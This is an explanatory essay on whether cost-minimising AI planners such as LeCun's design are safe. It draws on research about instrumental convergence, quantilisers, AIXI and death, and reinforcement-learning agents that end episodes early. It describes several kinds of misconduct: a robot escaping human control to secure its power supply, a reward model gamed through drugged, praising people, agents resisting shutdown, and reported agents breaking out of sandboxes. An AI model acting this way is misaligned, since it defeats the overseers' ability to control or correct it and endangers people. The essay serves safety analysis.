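The LessWrong post that shared the tweet argues that LeCun needs to distinguish convex from non-convex problems. A convex problem is like a landscape with a single valley, where walking downhill always leads to the lowest point. A non-convex problem can have many valleys of different depths, and most problems that people want advanced AI to solve are non-convex. This is true, but the distinction doesn't seem to help with elimination, because convexity makes the best plan easier to find without making it a plan people would like. If each van costs £100 a day, the bill is £100 times the number of vans, which is a convex function with its lowest point at zero vans.

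The post's other, stronger point is that few useful costs ever reach zero, because resources are limited and one aim gets in the way of another. The machine therefore always has something left to gain, and more money, power or control will usually help. Writers on AI call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different goals give a machine reasons to seek the same means.

One of the other replies on LessWrong was that reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which may have no upper limit. That fairly corrects "we only design machines that minimize costs" as a description of the field, but it doesn't apply to LeCun's own proposal. In his Harvard lecture, he recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of planning, except to repair the planner's predictions. Another reply was that a cost can reach zero while the thing people care about falls to a huge negative number.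 A third, the closest to the argument about expenses, was that if every human were dead, money would mean nothing and everything would cost zero.

In the neatest reply, a reader claimed to be a machine for minimising cost. The reader's cost was a weighted sum of deviations from several competing aims, which is roughly how LeCun describes his planner. The reader doubted that anyone should trust such a machine with unlimited power. Almost any person's behaviour fits this description, including a tyrant's. If so, minimising a cost does not by itself make something safe.

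An optimiser may also keep acting forever even though its expected cost converges. Suppose the firm has scrapped its vans, but there is a 1 per cent chance that an old parking fine of £100 will turn up, so the expected cost is £1. If each precaution, such as another letter to the council, halves that chance, the expected cost falls to 50p, 25p, 12.5p and so on, approaching zero without reaching it. Every further letter lowers the expected cost, so the optimiser always has a reason to write one.

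This changes if each letter costs a penny. The sixth letter saves about 1.6p, so it is worth sending, but the seventh would save only about 0.8p, so the optimiser stops at six. LeCun's floor matters here because it guarantees that the remaining savings become small, too small to justify expensive measures. But this limits the optimiser only if its objective counts what the measures cost. If the objective counts postage but not the council's time, the optimiser will keep sending letters until the next stamp costs more than the letter would save.

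### Byrnes on the cost module

*LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) is the most detailed criticism of LeCun's design. Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give brain-like AI good motivations, examines the part of the cost module that LeCun calls the intrinsic cost. This is a single number for the machine's "discomfort" at a given moment, and the machine is designed to keep it low over the long run. Pain makes it high and pleasure makes it, in LeCun's words, "low or negative", so the cost can fall below zero even in LeCun's design.

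LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include hunger, meaning a low battery, as well as pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that each of these gives the robot a reason to escape human control. If people might decline to recharge the robot, it can lower its expected hunger by securing its own power supply. Even when the battery is full, the robot can make it more certain to stay full, much as the firm can keep writing letters about the fine.

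Byrnes thinks removing the three drives would not be enough. The machine probably needs curiosity to learn at all, and an ordinary aim such as designing a better solar cell also gives it a use for power and resources. Treating the machine well would not be enough either, because people without kindness also feel hunger and pain, and feeding them does not make them kind.

LeCun's design does include terms meant to produce kindness. They would make it pleasant for the machine to be with people, receive praise and see joy, and unpleasant for it to see pain. LeCun gives no method for building these terms, so Byrnes guesses at one. Workers would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy and whether a human is in pain. Engineers would then train a neural network to reproduce the scores and freeze it inside the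 cost module.

Byrnes then imagines a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, which make them so delirious that they praise it for leaving the drips on. The machine has company, the people around it are joyful and grateful, and nobody is in pain. It gets a perfect score on every question, so in LeCun's terms this part of the cost is as low as it can be. Byrnes doesn't think this means the machine would want to do it, but guesses that some similar failure is likely.

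The technical reason is that the network and the critic, which estimates the future cost of a plan, were trained on ordinary scenes but must now evaluate extraordinary ones. Even infrequent errors can cause trouble, because the planner searches for low costs and is as likely to select a mistaken one as a real one. Byrnes gives the milder example of a machine that finds films of happy people rewarding, then finds them even more rewarding with certain odd textures because they fool the network.

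Some of this depends on Byrnes's guess about the details. LeCun's cost module would probably take the world model's summary of a scene as input instead of raw video, which might make trick films less of a problem. But the summaries change as the machine learns, while the cost module has to stay fixed, so it is unclear how the module could keep interpreting them correctly. Human brains have kind drives, so some mechanism for them exists, and Byrnes does not argue that the problem is insoluble. His criticism is that nobody knows how to write that mechanism down, and that LeCun gives it a few sentence fragments, although someone who proposed to breed an intelligent new species would have to settle the question before doing anything else.

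### LeCun's statements since 2025

LeCun has not become more worried, but his reasons now concern engineering more than the cost floor. In December 2025, he dismissed the idea of reaching superintelligence by scaling up language models (The Information Bottleneck, *EP20*, 2025), and AMI Labs is building world models instead. In a lecture the following April, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A planner with a world model would predict those outcomes, but whether it avoided harmful ones would depend on its cost module.

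In October 2026, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their limits. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his comments on the best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

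Later that month, in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that with proper safety standards, AI development is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He expects AI to improve gradually in many separate areas, so no system will suddenly become able to dominate people. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, he attributes the agent incidents to flaws in existing protections and thinks better architecture and safety engineering can repair them.

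LeCun concedes more than he may intend in his remark about the sandboxes. If the agents did exactly what people had asked and the result was a break-in, then a machine can do serious damage by following instructions literally, without rebelling, which is Russell's point. LeCun and Russell disagree about what to fix. LeCun would fix the sandbox, and a good sandbox does protect people from a bad objective for as long as it holds.

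### Three meanings of "bounded"

The tweet and the sandboxes both offer safety through a limit, but they limit different things. People who call an optimiser bounded may mean any of the following:

- The cost has a floor.
- The utility stops rising once a plan meets a target.
- The search for plans, or the scope of action, is limited.

"Spend as little as possible on the fleet" sets no target, only a floor of zero, and the plan that reaches it has no vans. "Get the bill down to £850 a day" sets a target that the firm can meet with all ten vans, so the optimiser has no reason to cut further. "Pick the cheapest of these five insurance policies" limits what the optimiser can do. None of the five policies involves scrapping vans, so the firm keeps them however bad the objective is.

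Every sum of money also has a bound of the first sort, because the amount of money in the world is finite. Safety depends on whether an acceptable plan reaches that bound.

### Refunds and other negative expenses

Some expenses can go below zero. Suppose each electric van costs a firm £100 a day to run and earns a subsidy of £120 a day, which the accounts record as a negative expense. Each van's net cost is then −£20 a day. Scrapping one would raise the total, so a cost minimiser keeps the vans it has and orders more. It continues even after total expenses fall below zero, and stops only when the subsidy runs out. If the rules don't require the vans to deliver anything, they can sit idle.

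Critics of cost minimisers sometimes complain both that expenses have no lower bound and that a machine would drive them to zero. These complaints describe different cases. If everything that incurs expenses has a positive cost, an optimiser drives expenses to zero, and the danger is that it removes all of those things. If some things have a negative cost and the optimiser can make more of them, expenses have no lower bound, and the danger is that it makes as many as it can. In a fleet where diesel vans have a positive cost and electric vans a negative one, the optimiser could do both, scrapping the diesel vans and adding more and more electric ones.

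Customers' payments are the most familiar negative expense. If a firm records the £150 a day that each van brings in as −£150, minimising expenses again means maximising profit, so the optimiser keeps all ten vans. It behaves better without the floor at zero that LeCun relies on than it did with it.

### A target of 15

A target looks safer than either case, since the optimiser can meet it and stop. Stuart Armstrong tested this idea in the Alignment Forum post on variance minimisation, using the example of a machine that makes widgets. The machine might benefit from taking control of much of the world if it were told to make as many as possible, or even just 10,000, but it seems likely to do only its job if told to make 15.

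The machine's utility is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets. This is zero when *v* is 15 and negative otherwise. Reversing the sign gives a cost with a floor at zero that measures the distance from a goal, which is what LeCun's task objective is.

The machine cannot be sure how many widgets a plan will produce, because deliveries arrive late and parts break. It therefore compares expected utilities, where E means the average over everything that might happen. Multiplying out the square gives

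E[−(*v* − 15)²] = −E(*v*²) + 30E(*v*) − 225.

The variance of *v*, which measures how widely it spreads around its average, is E(*v*²) − E(*v*)². Substituting for E(*v*²) gives

E[−(*v* − 15)²] = −var(*v*) − (E(*v*) − 15)².

The last term is zero for any plan that makes 15 widgets on average. The variance remains, so the machine can still improve its score by making the number of widgets more predictable.

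Suppose two plans both average 15 widgets. An ordinary workshop has a variance of 4, so its output is typically off by about 2 widgets. A tightly controlled one has a variance of 0.01 and is typically off by about 0.1, counting partly finished widgets as fractions. The expected utilities are −4 and −0.01, so the machine would choose the controlled workshop. It would do so even if that workshop averaged 14, because the expected utility would be −1.01. A target meant to limit what the machine does can therefore lead it to choose a plan that consistently falls slightly short of the target.

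Armstrong worries that control might involve building spare capacity, commanding the supply chain and removing people who might get in the way. This is most likely when the world is noisy, the machine can suppress the noise and the objective does not count the cost of doing so. LeCun would presumably accept that the world is noisy, since the Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports his view that most real-world information is far less predictable than language. In the Harvard lecture, his planner can prepare for either the average case or the worst. Planning for the worst case would not remove the incentive to suppress noise, because a machine that judges a plan by its worst outcome has a reason to prevent even rare disturbances.

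A penalty for taking control can reverse the result. Suppose the objective subtracts 5 for taking over the suppliers. The controlled workshop then scores −5.01, which is worse than the −4 it scores otherwise, so the machine leaves the suppliers alone. A penalty below 3.99 would not deter it. Once the variance is down to 0.01, no further measure can gain more than 0.01, so even a small penalty on further measures ends the process, as long as it exceeds 0.01. Without a penalty, the machine would still prefer 0.005 to 0.01, because an optimiser takes an improvement of any size. A gain is too small to matter only if something else in the objective outweighs it, or if the machine can accept a plan that isn't the best.

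Any utility that peaks at 15, squared or not, falls away on both sides and so penalises spread. A flat top weakens the incentive to reduce that spread. Suppose the machine gets 1 point for making between 10 and 20 widgets and nothing otherwise, and the ordinary workshop's output follows a bell curve that falls outside this range about 1.2 per cent of the time. Perfect control would then add only 0.012 points to the expected score, so the incentive is much weaker than before but not zero.

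### Satisficers

A *satisficer* would ignore it. The term, from the economist Herbert Simon, means a system that accepts any good-enough plan instead of looking for the best. If good enough means at least a 95 per cent chance of making between 10 and 20 widgets, the ordinary workshop qualifies and the system can stop looking.

Satisficing differs from maximising a utility with a flat top, although the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the van firm's target is to spend £850 or less a day. Careful saving has a 97 per cent chance of meeting the target, because insurance might go up, while scrapping the fleet is certain to meet it. A maximiser that scores 1 for meeting the target and 0 for missing it scraps the fleet to gain the extra 3 percentage points. A satisficer with a 95 per cent threshold accepts either plan.

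A satisficer would accept either making the savings or selling everything, because nothing in its objective favours one over the other. Its choice therefore depends on which plan it considers first. A search that starts from how the firm works today and makes small changes would probably reach the savings first. A search that begins with the plans that are simplest to describe might start with "sell everything". A satisficer might also hand the whole problem to a maximiser, since that would meet the target too.

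Setting the target also takes some knowledge. If the manager asks for £80 a day and the cheapest possible van costs £85, only an empty fleet meets the target. The manager may not have known that the target was impossible to meet with any van, and nothing in a satisficer's goal makes it report this when it finds a plan that meets the target.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* chooses among acceptable plans by limiting the search. It starts from plans that people regard as fairly safe, such as those human managers have used. It ranks them by the objective, keeps a fixed fraction from the top, and picks one at random.

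Suppose a record of 1,000 fleet managers' plans contains 700 that changed nothing, 290 that saved money on routes or insurance, 9 that sold one or two vans and 1 that scrapped the whole fleet. A cost minimiser picks the plan that scrapped the fleet. A quantiliser that keeps the cheapest tenth picks at random from 100 plans: the one that scrapped the fleet, the 9 that sold vans and the 90 that saved the most on routes or insurance. It has a 1 per cent chance of scrapping the fleet and a 90 per cent chance of choosing a plan that saves money and leaves the fleet intact.

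If the quantiliser keeps a fraction *q* of the plans, no plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original collection. With *q* at a tenth, a plan that one manager in 1,000 would choose has at most one chance in 100, and the average harm is at most ten times what the managers' plans would have caused. These limits hold without anyone listing the harms in advance, which is an advantage over guardrails. They weaken as *q* shrinks. A quantiliser that keeps only the cheapest hundredth scraps the fleet one time in ten, and one that keeps only the cheapest thousandth is an ordinary cost minimiser.

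The guarantee depends on the quality of the collection. In a declining industry where 50 managers in 1,000 closed down, closures would make up half of the cheapest tenth. For a problem that nobody has tackled before, there may be no record to draw on, and a collection of random actions would be mostly useless. The method is also weak where success requires an unusual plan, because it can multiply the chance of such a plan by at most 1/*q*, the same limit that applies to disastrous plans.

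Small risks also add up. A quantiliser that makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of scrapping a fleet, has about a 63 per cent chance of scrapping at least one. If the quantiliser kept the cheaper half of the plans instead of the cheapest tenth, the risk would fall to 0.2 per cent per decision, but two in five of those plans would change nothing.

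## When the optimiser's own running counts as a cost

Suppose a program that manages a fleet of vans costs £10 a day in electricity and licence fees, and its objective counts that money. The program then incurs expenses, as the vans do, and it can lower the total by switching itself off.

When the program switches itself off depends on whether its objective keeps counting costs after it stops. If the objective covers the firm's whole bill for the year, switching off immediately saves £3,650 but leaves ten vans costing £365,000, so the program does better to scrap the vans before switching itself off. If the objective covers only the costs that arise while the program is running, switching off immediately brings the total to zero, so the program has no reason to scrap the vans.

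Reinforcement learning agents usually have this narrower kind of objective. They add up the rewards they receive, and they receive none after they stop.

### Minus one against zero

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.1 at every step, and its discount factor is 0.9. If the agent continues for ever, its total is

−0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 − … = −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1.

An optimiser that receives a negative reward of any size at every step gets a higher total by stopping at once. Stopping gives it a total of 0, while continuing adds up negative numbers, so the total is below zero.

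A reward for finishing a job can make it worth continuing, but discounting means the reward must be larger. If the job takes ten steps, their total discounted cost is about 0.65, and a reward on the following step counts for only about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value. The agent will therefore start work only if the reward exceeds about 1.87.

Alice Gao's lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021) show how a robot's behaviour changes with the reward per step. The robot moves around a small grid with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. It sometimes slips sideways, so passing close to the bad exit is risky. At −0.04 a step, the robot takes a long, safe route to the good exit. Below about −1.63 a step, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one. If each step has a positive reward, however small, the robot never leaves.

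### Adding the same amount to every reward

Adding 0.2 to every reward in the first example makes each step worth +0.1 and continuing forever worth +1. Stopping is still worth 0, so an agent that would have stopped at once now runs forever.

This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward usually doesn't change which action is best. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves this for tasks that never end. If the discount factor is γ, adding (1 − γ)*c* to every reward raises the value of every action by *c*. Here (1 − 0.9) × 2 = 0.2, so adding 0.2 to every reward should raise every value by 2. The value of continuing does rise by 2, from −1 to +1, but the value of stopping stays at 0 because no rewards follow it. If the agent kept receiving 0.2 a step after it stopped, stopping would be worth 2 and would still beat continuing by 1.

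A 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell identifies changes to the reward that leave the best behaviour the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in tasks that end, whatever part of the change is left over at the end must also not depend on the agent's actions. To meet this condition in the example, the designer would have to give the agent a single reward of 2 when it stops, which is what all the missed rewards of 0.2 are worth.

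Sometimes nobody has chosen the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers programs that learn a score from people's choices between examples of behaviour and then use it as a reward. The score fits those choices equally well whatever constant is added to it, so the choices give no basis for picking one. But if some tasks take longer than others, the constant can determine whether the agent tries to finish.

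Even in a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward can make the best behaviour harder to learn. In the experiments in *Reward Centering* (2024), standard methods did much worse after this change, while methods that subtracted the average reward were unaffected.

### AIXI and death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the same effect in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It revises the weights as it gains experience and always takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. No computer could carry out this calculation in full.

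At each step, AIXI acts and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Some of the programs it considers get stuck and never produce the next percept, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, if it gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other percept 0.3, 0.1 is missing.

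Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. Such an agent chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again.

Death then has an implicit value of zero. The agent calculates the value of an action by multiplying the probability of each percept by the rewards that would follow, then adding the results. The missing 0.1 adds nothing to this sum, just as it would if it led to a state where the reward was always zero. Theorem 5 in the paper proves that the two cases are equivalent for any policy.

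The next two theorems concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start. Both assume at least one available action has a nonzero value.

- *Theorem 7:* if no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- *Theorem 8:* if all rewards are negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever one is available.

The proofs rely on certain death being worth zero. If rewards cannot be negative, some other action must be worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than zero.

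For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent can expect 0.3 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying alive is worth 3 and the agent avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −7 and the agent seeks death. Even an agent that could expect 0.99 per step, almost the maximum, would then seek death, because staying alive would be worth −0.1. An agent whose reward is minus its expenses would likewise seek death if it had to spend something at every step.

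Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safety device. A designer could give an agent negative rewards, so that once it became capable of destroying itself, it would do so instead of improving itself further. Because the agent's own goal would lead it to destroy itself, the device doesn't need a rule that the agent must not break. Most safety devices of this type do depend on such a rule, and a clever agent may find a way round it. Martin and colleagues admit that an agent with negative rewards would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to die would be a considerable design problem.

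That problem seems serious. Suppose the agent with −0.7 a step has no off switch, but can force someone to destroy it by spending three steps at −1 each. The discounted penalty for those steps is about 2.7, much less than the 7 for running indefinitely, so the agent does better by carrying out the plan. Its rewards may not penalise the harm to the person at all. The device also requires death to be hard enough to reach that the agent does some useful work first.

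AIXI itself has to learn about its environment. It can never observe its own death, so everything it observes is evidence that it survives. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. After surviving ten steps, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of about 26 per cent, and after 50 steps about 0.5 per cent, even if it is in the dangerous one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the course of action it actually takes.

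But AIXI may still believe that it would die if it acted differently. If the only danger is a cliff and AIXI never jumps, it learns nothing about the cliff by surviving. An AIXI with negative rewards could therefore still expect the jump to kill it, but it might stop expecting death from risks it had already survived. These complications don't arise in Theorem 8 because AIμ already knows which actions are fatal.

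### Missing probability as ignorance

The results also depend on treating missing probability as death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that stops producing predictions may just be a poor predictor of a world that continues.

They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability among the possible futures and values its plan by the worst distribution. This calculation, called a *Choquet integral*, comes from the theory of imprecise probability.

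If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst future is zero reward for ever, so the ignorant agent gives its plans the same values as an agent that expects death. With negative rewards, the two agents' values differ. If the lowest reward is −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an action with all its probability missing is worth 0 to the agent that expects death and −10 to the ignorant one. The ignorant agent has no reason to seek such an action, so the argument behind Theorem 8 fails.

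But pessimism does not always make the agent more careful. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction. The first step's reward has a weight of 1/2, and each later weight is half the previous one. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if the interaction really ends, so the safe action is better. But the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst future an ignorant agent can imagine is a reward of 1 at every step, for ever. The risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it.

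Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. One could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

### Agents that end episodes early

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar hidden zero, although it has no missing probabilities. Training usually consists of *episodes*, each one attempt at a task. When an episode ends, for example because a robot has fallen over, most software sets the value of everything afterwards to zero.

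*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sign of the reward can affect how long an agent keeps running in imitation learning, where it learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a piece of behaviour came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on *D*. One common formula, −log(1 − *D*), is always positive, so the agent gains by continuing, while another, log *D*, is always negative, so it gains by finishing. A third formula can give either sign, but its rewards are mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent's attempts from the expert's. Agents then commonly ended their episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

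Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the sign alone by using the positive formula with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and received the same reward at every step whatever it did. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, because it kept receiving rewards as long as it stayed upright. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

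This kind of bias can make a bad method look good on a task that suits it. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes two test tasks that are identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. A method that always ends early does well on the negative task and badly on the positive one.

The most direct test of shifting rewards is in Kobayashi's *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023). In one simulated task, an agent had to balance a double pendulum, and the episode ended if it fell. The original rewards were positive. With the value after the episode's end set to zero, as is usual, one learning algorithm reached an average score of about 5,501. Kobayashi then subtracted 10, the maximum reward, from every reward, which made letting the pendulum fall the quickest way to stop losing points. The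 algorithm's average fell to about 36, and a second algorithm's fell from about 8,662 to 36.

Kobayashi found the same behaviour in a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. It had to swing as far as possible with its joints moving together, and all its rewards were negative. An episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than one ampere. When the value after failure was set to zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as it could. Each method had only three training runs, but the result agrees with the simulations.

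In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm trained to avoid pillars may have learned to crash into them to avoid further penalties. Each step carried a penalty of 0.05. In early runs, a collision ended the episode, and one version of the agent came to collide every time. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars at a penalty of 0.2 a step. If a collision in the early runs carried the same penalty, it added only as much as four ordinary steps, so crashing early could have reduced the total. But the agent may simply have failed to learn the task.

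Language models can learn to avoid penalties by doing nothing. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a model to prove theorems using only a penalty for steps that caused errors. The easiest way to avoid errors was not to attempt a proof, and the success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. A reward for successful proofs would have given the model an incentive to attempt them. Developers sometimes also penalise stopping too soon. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty of 0.1 for an agent that quits before using its tools a minimum number of times.

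### Putting a value on the end

The usual fix is to set the end state's value deliberately instead of leaving it at zero. If every step after the end has reward *r*, the end state is worth *r*/(1 − γ). In the opening example, a reward of −0.2 a step after stopping makes stopping worth −2, so the agent continues.

*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) deals with this in a task very close to minimising expenses. An agent had to solve a design problem with as few calls as possible to an expensive simulator, and it lost 1 point for each call. An agent that never called the simulator would have scored zero, the maximum, without solving the problem. The researchers therefore added a penalty that set the score for any failed attempt one point below the worst possible score for a successful one. With a limit of 50 calls, for example, a success would score at least −50 and a failure would always score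 −51.

That calculation requires a known limit on costs. Kostrikov and colleagues instead had the agent learn the value of ending from the demonstrations. They added a marker for the state after the end, so that the discriminator could learn whether experts tended to reach it. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to reach the block. But as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out, the method turns a task that ends into one that continues for ever, and someone has to add the new states to the environment.

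Calculating the end value directly from the formula was much less stable in Kostrikov and colleagues' experiments. *LS-IQ* (2023) uses the formula anyway, giving the highest reward to end states that the expert reached and the lowest to those that the agent reached.

Kobayashi always sets the value after the end lower than the agent would otherwise expect, but lowers it less if the situation had already settled. With negative rewards, this raised the two algorithms' pendulum scores from about 36 to 6,020 and 8,132, and the real robot learned to swing. But on some tasks the agent seemed to keep exploring when it should have accepted a good result.

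Common test environments treat the end of a run differently. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), one simulated robot loses a point on its last step, another can never score below zero on any step, and a third earns a bonus of 1 for each step, including the last. If no step can score below zero, the optimiser has no incentive to stop early, because continuing can never score worse than stopping.

Assigning a low value to stopping also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. If continuing is worth −1 and stopping is worth −2, the agent gains by spending anything less than 1 to prevent a shutdown. It is indifferent only when stopping and continuing are worth the same, and the value of continuing changes whenever its expected costs do.

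## The view that constraints on outcomes solve the problem

An optimiser that is required to deliver something can't get the best score by doing nothing. Engineers include such a requirement in nearly every cost problem they solve, and many of them would say that the argument about expenses leaves it out.

The missing line is an output condition. In the economics textbook, a firm buys quantities *x* of inputs such as labour and machinery at prices *w*, and uses them to produce *f*(*x*) units of output. Its problem is to

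minimise *w*·*x* subject to *f*(*x*) ≥ *y*,

where *w*·*x* is the total bill and *y* is the output the firm has promised. Without the condition, and with every price above zero, the answer is to buy nothing. AMPL's *Diet and Other Input Models*, a textbook chapter on writing such problems for a computer, notes that maximising models tend to have upper limits on resources, while minimising models are more likely to have lower limits on certain qualities of the solution. A student who leaves out the lower limit gets a column of zeros and goes back to put it in.

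Suppose each of the ten vans carries 90 parcels a day and the firm must deliver 450. The optimiser keeps five vans, which cost £500 a day in total, and scraps the other five. The delivery requirement is a side constraint on outcomes, so it protects vans and drivers only as far as they are needed to meet it. If a courier offered to take the parcels for £1 each, the bill would fall to £450 and the optimiser would scrap all ten vans, though the customers might not notice. The requirement also depends on how the firm counts deliveries. If the figure comes from the drivers' scanners, the cheapest way to reach 450 may be to scan the parcels in the depot without delivering them.

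### The price of a missing parcel

Firms often use a penalty instead of a strict rule. Let the penalty be *p* pounds for each parcel short of 450, and leave out the scrapping fee. With *n* vans, where *n* is at most five, the daily cost is

100*n* + *p*(450 − 90*n*) = 450*p* + (100 − 90*p*)*n*.

Each van adds £100 in upkeep and saves 90*p* in penalties. If *p* is below 100/90, about £1.11, every van costs more than it saves, so the optimiser scraps them all and pays the penalties. At £1 a parcel, it pays £450 a day in penalties instead of £500 for five vans. At £1.20, the penalties would come to £540, so it keeps the five vans. The £2,000 fee for scrapping each van lowers the threshold only slightly, to about £1.05 over a year.

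The threshold of £1.11 is also the *shadow price* of the delivery rule, which is the increase in the minimum cost when the rule requires one more parcel. If the firm can hire vans for part of a day, delivering 451 parcels instead of 450 raises the cost from £500 to about £501.11. An optimiser that may either deliver the extra parcel or pay the penalty will choose whichever is cheaper.

Mathematicians call a penalty *exact* if it leads to the same best plans as the constraint it replaces. *Exact penalty functions and global saddle points of augmented Lagrangians* (2025) requires this to hold at every penalty above some finite size, and calls the smallest such size the "least exact penalty parameter". According to *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011), a penalty is exact for well-behaved problems if the penalty per unit exceeds the largest shadow price (Lagrange multiplier).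 A penalty of exactly 100/90 pounds is not enough, because keeping the vans and scrapping them then cost the same.

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose the firm charges *k* times the square of the number of missing parcels, so that small shortfalls cost very little. The optimiser then leaves 1.11/(2*k*) parcels undelivered, which is about 56 if *k* is a penny and about half a parcel if *k* is £1. The shortfall shrinks as *k* grows but never reaches zero. As *Path Following in the Exact Penalty Method of Convex Programming* (2012) explains, an exact penalty avoids this problem, but the designer usually doesn't know the shadow prices in advance.

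The right penalty is harder to guess when the firm can only hire whole vans. If the target rises to 451 parcels, the firm needs a sixth van for a single parcel, and the penalty must exceed £100 to make that van worth keeping. Some customers also cost more to reach than others. A penalty of £1.20 keeps the town deliveries going, but a farm that costs £12 to reach gets no deliveries.

An enormous penalty can make the optimiser overspend to prevent unlikely failures. At £1 million a parcel, a one-in-5,000 chance each day of missing one delivery counts as an expected cost of £200 a day, so the optimiser will keep an idle van at £100 a day to prevent it. A strict rule avoids the need to choose a penalty, but when snow closes the roads, no plan satisfies the rule and the program returns no answer.

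### Power cuts as the cheapest plan

Electricity planners often face this choice. They use programs to find which power stations to build, run and close at the lowest total cost, with the output condition that demand for electricity is met. Because meeting all demand may be impossible on a bad day, the programs usually allow *load shedding* (disconnecting some customers) at a price per megawatt-hour called the value of lost load. In a forum thread, *what is the effect of adding load_shedding on the network* (spiderman FME, 2022), Fabian Neumann explains that the model PyPSA-Eur represents load shedding as an extra generator at each point in the network, with a very high running cost.

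If the price placed on cutting off customers is too low, the program disconnects them even when power stations could supply them. Energy Exemplar's *Transmission Internal VoLL*, a page in the manual for a grid-planning program, warns that this can happen at $250 per megawatt-hour, a value some markets use. Suppose a station can supply another megawatt-hour for $60 in fuel, but doing so uses up a scarce emissions allowance with a shadow price of $300. The full cost is $360, so cutting off a customer at $250 is cheaper. The software therefore decides using a much higher internal price, 100,000 by default, and uses the market's figure when it reports prices afterwards.

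One study suggests that a moderately wrong price for lost load need not ruin a plan. *Long-duration electricity storage needs for coping with Dunkelflaute events in Europe* (2024) examined long spells with little wind or sun, using prices from €1,000 to €20,000 per megawatt-hour. At the lower prices, power cuts mainly replaced equipment for discharging long-term storage and other flexible capacity. The system's energy storage needs and total cost fell by no more than 1 per cent. The results come from one weather year and one arrangement of the network.

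Zampara, Ávila and Papavasiliou (2025), in *Capacity Expansion Planning under Uncertainty subject to Expected Energy Not Served Constraints*, compared a price with an explicit limit on a much larger scale. Their model covers 56 zones of the European grid and 35 weather scenarios. It can build thermal power stations or retire existing ones to save their fixed costs, so the power stations are in the same position as the vans. The official European assessment makes these decisions using a price on unmet demand. Zampara and colleagues instead set a limit on expected unmet demand in each zone and used an algorithm to find the price that would enforce it. The algorithm started at €50 per megawatt-hour, then raised the price wherever unmet demand was above the limit and lowered it wherever unmet demand was below. The search took 53 rounds and four days.

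The resulting prices averaged roughly €15,000, about the same as the single price in the official study, but they varied widely between zones. A planner who used the single price everywhere would build about 40 per cent more new capacity. With separate limits, investment cost 38 per cent less and the whole system 1.6 per cent less. So even a good average price can be too high in one place and too low in another, as the single penalty was for the town and the farm.

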